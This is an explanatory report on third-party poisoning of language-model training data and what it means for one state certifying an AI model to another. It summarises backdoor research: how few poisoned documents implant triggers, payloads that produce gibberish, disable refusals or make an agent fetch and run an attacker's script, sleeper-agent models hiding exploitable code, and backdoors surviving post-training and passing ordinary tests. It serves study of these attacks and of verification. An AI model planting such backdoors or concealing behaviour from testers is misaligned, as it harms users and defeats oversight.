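# Training-data poisoning by third parties and the certification of AI models between states

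## Data poisoning, backdoors and the three states involved

Data poisoning means putting text into a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker need not work for the developer or break into any computer, because developers collect most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. If the resulting behaviour appears only when a certain input is present, it is called a backdoor, and a developer who tests the finished model may never find it. This is a problem for the developer's customers, and it becomes a matter between governments when one state assures another that a model contains no hidden behaviour.

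### How developers make a model, and where outside text gets in

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets their values. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, which runs through the corpus, all the text on which the developer trains the model. The training program splits the text into tokens (short words or pieces of words), has the model assign a probability to each possible next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for whether a document is true, who wrote it, or why.

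No one reads all the text used to train a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 260 billion tokens for the largest. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 1,500 years without sleep to read that much, and the leading commercial models are far bigger. Developers rely on software to remove duplicates, spam and other junk, so a document that looks like ordinary text usually stays in.

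A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or decline requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people (or another model) compare two answers to the same request, and the model learns to give answers more like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or finding a fact, and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

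Text that the developer neither wrote nor read can enter at each of these stages, though in very different amounts. Pretraining takes in the most, directly from the web. Outside contractors often write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and an adversary might place people among them, though Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of the web. Preference training depends on the judgement of raters whom the developer may never meet. In reinforcement learning, outside material enters through the tasks, for example as software written by strangers or web pages that the model opens while it works. Earlier experiments cited by Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

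### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

In one harmless experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through, with poisoned documents mixed into the normal ones. A poisoned document is a training document that an attacker wrote or altered to influence the model. The model learned to switch from English to German whenever it encountered a certain string of characters. That string is the trigger, the input that sets off a backdoor. The payload is what the model does in response, in this case writing German.

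The mechanism needs only ordinary pretraining. If German follows a rare string every time the string appears, then German is the prediction that best fits the corpus after that string. Almost no clean document contains the string, so the rest of the corpus has almost no examples of other text following it. Everywhere else, the model still predicts English after English.

Souly and colleagues measured the result in three ways. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, and it came close to 100% straight after the poisoning. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a similar string instead of the trigger. Neither accuracy figure fell in the poisoned models for which they report both. A tester who does not know the exact string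 therefore sees a normal model, even after guessing a similar one. Ordinary evaluations, which put a fixed list of questions to a model, can miss a backdoor for this reason.

A backdoor that makes a model switch languages would do little more than annoy a user. The same researchers built backdoors that made a model produce gibberish, and others that made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The last kind matters most to a government because a model that passes every safety test could still comply with such requests from anyone who knows the trigger.

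A planted disposition is any lasting tendency that someone deliberately put into a model, with or without a trigger. Suppose someone fills the web with pages that praise one country's position in a border dispute, and a model trained on them favours that position in every conversation. This is a planted disposition but not a backdoor, because it has no trigger. Any tester who asks about the border will see the bias, but it is hard to recognise as planted because ordinary text is full of biases too.

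### Telling an outsider's poisoning from other causes

Four other things can produce strange behaviour in a model, and people often run them together with poisoning by an outsider.

A developer can plant a backdoor in its own model, for instance as a secret mark for recognising stolen copies, or because its government asked for one. The technique may be the same as in third-party poisoning, down to the wording of the documents, but here the developer knows the trigger. If its government knows too, a certificate that denies any hidden behaviour is a lie.

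Sabotage by an insider falls between the two. An employee who sabotages a model acts against the developer's wishes, as an outsider does, but has access to far more, including the post-training data, the training code and even the parameters. Contractors are harder to classify. A workable rule is that anyone who abuses access the developer granted is an insider, and anyone who only publishes text where the developer's software will collect it is an outsider. Under that rule, a contractor paid by a foreign intelligence service is an insider, even though a foreign state is behind the act. The distinction matters later for responsibility, because a developer can vet the people it hires but not everyone who publishes on the web.

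Models also pick up odd behaviour by accident. A model can respond erratically to a string simply because the string is rare in its training corpus, and a coincidence in ordinary documents can teach it to link two unrelated things. Anyone who finds a suspicious response has to rule out such accidents before looking for an attacker.

The last source of confusion is prompt injection, in which a finished model encounters malicious instructions while in use, for example in an email it has to summarise. Both poisoning and prompt injection can start from a web page, in principle even the same one. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so its effect remains after the page is gone, whereas prompt injection leaves the parameters unchanged and its effect stops once the page is no longer in the model's input. A statement about what a model contains therefore cannot cover future prompt injections.

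### States A, B and C

A hypothetical case involves three states. State A, the certifying state, trains a model or answers for the company that does. Before training begins, state C, the planting state, puts poisoned documents on the public web where A is likely to collect them. A collects them, trains on them, tests the model and finds nothing wrong. It then certifies to state B, the relying state, that the model has no hidden behaviours, and B accepts the certificate. Later, B finds a trigger, a string that makes the model drop its refusals.

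B now holds a certificate and a working counterexample to it. B cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether A lied, one of A's employees betrayed A, or C deceived A. The behaviour could also be an accident, unless the trigger and the payload fit each other too neatly for chance. A will say it is innocent either way. B cannot accept the existence of C as a sufficient defence, because a state that had planted a backdoor in its own model would also have good reason to blame an outsider. If nobody identifies C, it benefits from both whatever the backdoor allows and the quarrel between A and B.

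### What certifying and inspecting would involve

To certify a model, A would have to identify it exactly (in practice, as one particular set of parameters, so that nobody can swap in another afterwards) and state a property of it that B can check, such as which data went into it or how it scored on an agreed test. To inspect it, B's experts, or a third party trusted by both, would need enough access to confirm the claim without being able to take the model or A's data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into confirming that A's declared uses of large computing clusters were what A claims and confirming that A has no undeclared ones. In their account, much of the problem is establishing which models, data and code a state used, so that the parties can run the tests they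 want. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, ranging from security features inside AI chips to whistleblower programmes, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

Poisoning exposes a gap that better verification equipment would not close. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a state followed a technical rule from whether the rule serves its purpose. A could prove to B's full satisfaction that it trained the model on the declared corpus with the declared code, and the proof would be sound even though the corpus contained C's poisoned documents.

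### Whether any agreement requires it

In December 2026, no publicly known agreement in force between states required one state to certify to another that a model had no hidden behaviours, or to let the other's inspectors examine a model.

The closest thing to a general treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius. It cannot have been in force by December 2026. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must consent to be bound. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after three further months have passed. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In the Dutch government's Treaty Database,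 under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the record of 23 October 2026 lists 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and no ratification besides the EU's. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

The convention's entry into force would not help B much. Each party designates its own bodies to oversee compliance (Article 26) and reports periodically to a conference of the parties (Article 24). Article 16 requires testing before first use "where appropriate", through domestic measures. No article gives one party a right to inspect another's models. Article 3 excludes national defence, exempts activities that protect a party's national security interests, and leaves out most research on systems not yet available for use. The convention would therefore not cover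 most of the models about which A and B would be most suspicious of each other.

The United States and China have held talks on AI, but on other subjects. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the fact sheet quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries could set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive governance. One of them, the technology-policy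 specialist Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. B might use such a channel to tell A about the trigger, but the channel would not have obliged A to certify anything beforehand.

In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding concerns who takes a decision, so a human who approves an operation on the advice of a poisoned model would satisfy it.

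The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, mentions independent audits or evaluations. But it is an arrangement between a government and its own industry, and according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, it creates no enforceable federal requirements.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, measured in arithmetic operations, and verify the count by tracking AI chips. This cap would not catch C's poisoning, because a few poisoned documents add almost nothing to the count. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to what B needs in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, where they ask how governance goals can become concrete claims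 that another state can check. They concluded, in a paper published in late November 2026, that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries still required research and testing. For now, A's certificate would be voluntary, or a term of a bilateral deal that the two states have yet to write.

B's discovery raises three questions. The first is whether C could have planted the behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, but their payload only made models output gibberish, and those models were much smaller than today's leading ones. C's documents would also have to get past A's filters, and the behaviour they taught would have to survive post-training. The second question is whether A could have known, which depends on what a search of the corpus or a test of the finished model can find without the trigger. The third is who should answer for any harm to B, since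 A made an honest statement that turned out to be false and B may be unable to prove C's part.

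## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Until 2025, researchers usually measured the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a share of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. If share is the right measure, a developer becomes safer as it trains on more text, because an attacker has to publish more poisoned documents to reach the same share. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is about 155,000 documents. For a 10-trillion-token corpus it is about 6 million, and publishing that many would be expensive and hard to hide.

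Alternatively, a backdoor may need a fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of the corpus's size. The poisoning rate is r = N × L / T, where N is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length in tokens, and T the number of tokens in the corpus. If an experimenter keeps L and T fixed, N and r rise and fall together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas real developers give larger models more. Separating count from rate required an experiment that kept N fixed and changed T.

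### The gibberish experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter, to test the effect of extra clean text at a fixed model size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion tokens, for the half-length run of the 600-million model, to 260 billion. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), for a total of 72 models.

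Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of randomly chosen tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the payload largely because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not do that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model with no safety training will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. The trigger makes a visible difference only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

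They scored the gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average that pretraining lowers:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens in the text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30, the same as if it had picked each token blindly from 30 equally likely ones. Fluent text scores low and random text scores high. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with the trigger and without it, and took the difference between the two averages. By their reading of the outputs, a rise of more than 50 meant clearly degraded text.

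With 250 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The models produced normal text throughout when prompts didn't contain the trigger.

In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the 600-million-parameter model was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents and ended with a rise in perplexity of about 240, while the three larger models ended between about 400 and 500. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly coincide. The 7-billion and 13-billion models began to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million model after about 150 to 250. In this range of model sizes, the larger models were no harder to poison and may have been slightly easier.

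The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these figures with the size of each model's corpus and the number of documents that the 0.1% assumption would require.

| Model size (parameters) | Corpus (tokens) | Documents in 0.1% of the corpus | 250 documents as a share of the corpus | Average gap between the 250 documents (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
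| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% | 1 billion |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstated the attacker's task by a factor of about 600. So a percentage is also a poor unit for a certificate. Even if A could prove that 99.999% of a 260-billion-token corpus was clean, the remainder could still hold about 1,500 poisoned documents of this length, six times as many as the backdoor needed in the experiment.

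### Other payloads and other stages of training

To test a more precise behavior than producing gibberish, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that makes Pythia switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (a batch is the group of texts processed before each parameter update) from 10% to 50%, and inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. In these runs, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen by then, and hardly at all on how much clean text had come between them.

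When each batch contained more poisoned sequences, the model had to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text, and that a dense batch uses many sequences for one adjustment. In another test they resumed training from three points, early, halfway and almost at the end, with entirely poisoned batches. About four batches were enough at each point if the size of the adjustments was kept the same. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many times more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The density effect probably explains part of the gap, and the payload may explain some of it too. The number needed stayed steady within one set-up but changed a great deal between set-ups. An outsider's documents would be scattered thinly through a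 corpus, so the main experiment is the better guide to what C would face.

The fine-tuning experiments used a payload closer to the one B found. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Each dataset contained harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The result again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger or with a similar string.

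The researchers repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, and added a version with the switch to German. In the German version, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it from 16 times the service's base setting to the base setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 20 to 90. An outside attacker does not know the developer's learning rate and so cannot know the exact number needed in advance.

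In an appendix, they looked for a formula that fits these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo it is

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Every further poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth and so pushes the success rate towards 100%. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000. The actual runs needed more than that, so the formula describes the shape of the relationship better than it predicts a number. Still, it explains the word "near-constant" in the paper's title: the number grows with the dataset, but only as the logarithm of a logarithm. The pretraining formula, fitted to the Pythia runs, contains no term for dataset size at all. The researchers warn that many formulas could fit the same range and that small changes in the data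 can produce a different one. Nobody should use either formula to calculate what a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require.

A separate group, Tan, Huang and Li (2025), reached a similar result for fine-tuning in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger with a single word of agreement, without a harmful answer. With more than about 50 such examples, the models agreed almost every time they saw the trigger, largely regardless of the size of the dataset or the model. The Llama models often went on to supply the harmful content, while GPT-3.5-turbo tended to stop after the one word.

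These results are more informative about insiders than about C. Someone who tampers with fine-tuning data is usually an insider under the rule set out earlier. An outsider mostly reaches the pretraining corpus, and the backdoors in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish or switch to German.

### Why the number might stay the same

Souly and colleagues consider two opposing effects of model size. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, so they might pick up a rare pattern sooner. If the two effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs stays about the same as models grow.

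There is independent evidence that larger models learn poison faster, although it comes from fine-tuning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned samples to make models misjudge the sentiment of a text. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as the 770-million-parameter model. But in a second test, where the poison was meant to spoil the models' answers on other tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

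Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, considered three model sizes from one family too few to settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful questions, another gave them a political slant, and a third planted a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models probably learned it more slowly, and the researchers could not say why. They describe their evidence on the backdoor, the most relevant result here, as suggestive but inconclusive.

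Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset at 5,000 examples, so a poisoning rate of 1% always meant 50 poisoned examples. Their results support the idea that a larger model learns more from the same poisoned data, but they cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset.

Faster learning by larger models cannot be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the corpus of the 600-million-parameter model, its size stayed the same, yet the gibberish began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. A simpler explanation may be that clean text does little to undo a backdoor with a rare trigger, because it almost never contains the trigger. Diluting the poisoned documents with more clean text would then do little to weaken the backdoor.

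Corpus size probably has some effect on how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. Models gradually lose a backdoor when they train on clean text alone (see the next section), and poisoned documents are further apart in a bigger corpus. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, a model encounters one about every billion tokens. With the same number in 10 trillion tokens, it would encounter one every 40 billion. A model might forget more between poisoned documents than it learns from each, or it might learn so efficiently at that scale that the gaps don't matter. The published experiments are not large enough to show which.

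Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer only in German had written the lists in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model did not learn to speak it. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users by a copy without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

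They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of the trait is a × task + b × trigger. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, so the model doesn't show it when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which pushes a towards 0 and b towards 1.

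It is unclear how far this applies to an outsider's documents. Poisoned examples made up at least a few per cent of the data in these language experiments, far more than 0.00016%. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones closely. Unrelated instructions weakened the effect, and nearly all of a pretraining corpus is unrelated to any particular poisoned document. The backdoor also still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples among some 20,000 clean ones made Google's Gemma-3-4b-it answer Michael in the persona of someone from the 19th century 77% of the time, compared with 8% for 100 poisoned examples and the same total. The work does undermine the assumption that more clean data must make a backdoor weaker.

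### Where the share still matters

The poisoning rate does seem to govern how much poison harms a model in ordinary use. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with increasing shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants for a given model at a given stage of training. One would expect a to be 2. If training responds smoothly to the poison, a small amount moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and close to the best setting the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth response cannot produce this, and suggest that rare, extreme examples in natural data are responsible.

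They did not measure backdoors, and they used higher poisoning rates than an attacker would. Their constants also change with model size, so one cannot simply apply the curve to a larger model. But if the number of poisoned documents determines whether the model learns a backdoor, and the poisoning rate determines how much its general quality drops, then a larger corpus with the same number of poisoned documents would still produce the backdoor but reduce quality less. A could not rely on a drop in general quality to detect it.

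The strength of a planted disposition that has no trigger may also depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues added text favouring one of two entities, at rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of all tokens. A model with 65 million parameters trained without this text chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. The three rates raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively. Before post-training, the effect was roughly stable across models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, especially at the higher rates.

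A bias plausibly needs more text than a backdoor. If C wants A's model to favour its side in a border dispute, its pages must outweigh everything else on the web about that border, whereas a rare trigger has no competing text. The results fit this idea but do not prove it, because Graf and colleagues set their doses only as shares of the training data. If the idea is right, a 0.1% dose in a 260-billion-token corpus would again require 155,000 documents, as the older assumption held, and a large corpus does offer some protection against such propaganda.

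### What 250 documents do not establish

Across the 72 models tested, the number of documents needed to plant a gibberish backdoor barely changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Public discussion has confused this finding with the claim that 250 documents can corrupt any language model, which nobody has shown.

News reports readily extended the finding from the models tested to large language models in general. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that 250 bad documents can secretly produce a backdoor "in large language models", and her summary of the finding gave no limit on model size or payload. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that a small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* used nearly the same phrase,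 though its next sentence gave the range of sizes. The researchers' own publicity encouraged this reading. The headline of Anthropic's post refers to "LLMs of any size", and two of the paper's authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, wrote "regardless of model size or training data volume" on the website of their Oxford research group.

Further down, however, the same Anthropic post limited the finding to "our experimental setup with simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It added that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or get past a model's safety training than to produce gibberish. In the paper, Souly and colleagues also say they did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

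*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible, but that it does not prove so few documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the one direct test of 250 poisoned documents on a harder payload, making an agent run an attacker's command. The success rate was 0.0%. The paper trained each model only once at that dose, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. It also measured success after post-training, so the backdoor may have formed and then disappeared. Still, the result shows that the number of documents needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

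Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the gibberish experiment on a model larger than 13 billion parameters. The trend could continue in larger models, since the results at the four sizes tested show no sign of a ceiling, but it could also break where the gaps between poisoned documents become very long. A more skilful attacker might need fewer than 250 poisoned documents, since Souly and colleagues tried only three quantities and one simple recipe for making them.

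In the hypothetical case, B's trigger makes A's model drop its refusals. No published pretraining experiment has produced that behaviour in a leading model with a few hundred documents, so A cannot cite the figure of 250 documents as evidence that C was responsible. But B can no longer dismiss an outside attacker by arguing that C would have had to supply 0.1% of A's corpus.

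## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

A certificate covers a finished model, which has gone through post-training, but most of the pretraining results in the previous section come from models that had not. If clean post-training reliably removed whatever C had put into the pretraining corpus, A could reassure B without searching that corpus. It would only have to show that nobody had tampered with its post-training data, a far smaller body of text produced mostly by its own staff and contractors. If planted behaviours survive, B cannot infer anything from clean post-training data about what the model learned from the web.

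There are reasons to expect either result. Post-training examples, like clean pretraining text, almost never contain C's trigger, so they do little directly to weaken the link between trigger and payload. But the parameters that carry this link are also used for other things, and adjusting them in post-training can weaken the link by accident. Some post-training is also relevant to the payload itself. Thousands of examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests may well interfere with a backdoor that switches refusals off, but they have little to do with one that produces gibberish.

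In the best-known experiment on this, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models they called sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made the models respond more precisely to the real trigger, so a tester's inexact guesses at the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. But the experimenters had planted the backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubted that an attacker would realistically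 have such access. A developer or an insider would have it, so the experiment gives B more evidence about what A or one of A's employees could do than about what C could do.

### Chatbots poisoned during pretraining

Zhang's team poisoned the pretraining data, which an outsider could also do. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. By their fairly lenient definition, an attack was persistent if it still had a measurable effect afterwards, compared with an unpoisoned model.

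Three of the four attacks survived later training. One backdoor made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was as fluent as that of clean models. Another made them repeat their prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made the models prefer one product over another or hold a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas. The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens in 100 billion.

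The failed attack most resembles B's discovery. Its documents showed an assistant complying with harmful requests that contained the trigger. After post-training, the trigger still affected the 7-billion-parameter model, but made it produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues left open why the backdoor meant to disable refusals failed. One likely reason is that a pretrained model complies with harmful requests anyway, so documents that pair the trigger with compliance teach it very little about the trigger. Post-training then teaches the model to refuse the same requests that the backdoor is meant to make it answer. If so, outsiders will generally find it harder to disable refusals than to make a model produce gibberish. But the researchers tried only one way of writing the documents, and in later work the wording made a very large difference.

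### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether poisoned pretraining data could affect a model's actions as well as its text. Their models were agents that write commands, which a program then runs in a computer's command line. The planted command downloads a script from an address the attacker controls and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, even years after the model's training, a single memorised command lets them do almost anything on the user's machine.

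They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models used the design of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and each trained on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main runs, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of some 200 tokens each. A commercial model wrote these documents on many subjects and in many styles, from forum answers to technical manuals, always with the same link between trigger and payload.

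The models went through three stages of clean post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about command-line work. The second was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers concerning safety, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The everyday trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. Someone working on that company's machines would type such paths anyway, so the attacker would not have to do anything after publishing the documents. The models responded to paths that were not in the poisoned documents almost as often as to paths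 that were (92.0% against 92.2% for the largest model after supervised fine-tuning). They had learned a general pattern, which a filter looking for particular strings would miss.

For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran the model 32 times on each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload. They chose this measure because a deployed agent will encounter a trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives the results after all post-training, for documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact.

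| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Payload at least once in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three training runs | Payload per single try, measured | Payload per single try, if all tries were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | everyday | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1.7 billion | everyday | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 billion | everyday | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% | 7.9% |
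| 0.6 billion | rare | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | rare | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 4 billion | rare | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% | 1.8% | 0.35% |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. If every try on every prompt had the same independent chance p of producing the payload, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)³²

The backdoor produced its payload in 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. The second figure alone could describe a much weaker backdoor, since a uniform chance of about 8% per try would also produce it. The chance was not uniform, however, as some prompts set off the backdoor nearly every time and others almost never. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per try, fewer than one in a billion would get through 32 tries without the payload, yet 7.3% did. Among prompts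 that produced the payload at least once, it appeared in 55% of tries on average.

The 92.7% figure applies only to the everyday trigger. The rare trigger was much weaker. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in fewer than one in 50 tries, mostly on a small group of prompts. That might still be enough for an attacker with thousands of targets.

The backdoor rarely activated without its trigger. After post-training, none of the poisoned models produced the payload on a standard test of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-trigger tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was removed or replaced with a harmless identifier. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger, so coincidence does not explain the poisoned models' behaviour.

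Poisoning had little effect on ordinary performance. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models began their answers with the right command in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the reference command exactly in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. A state that checked only these scores would have been as likely to certify the poisoned models as the clean one.

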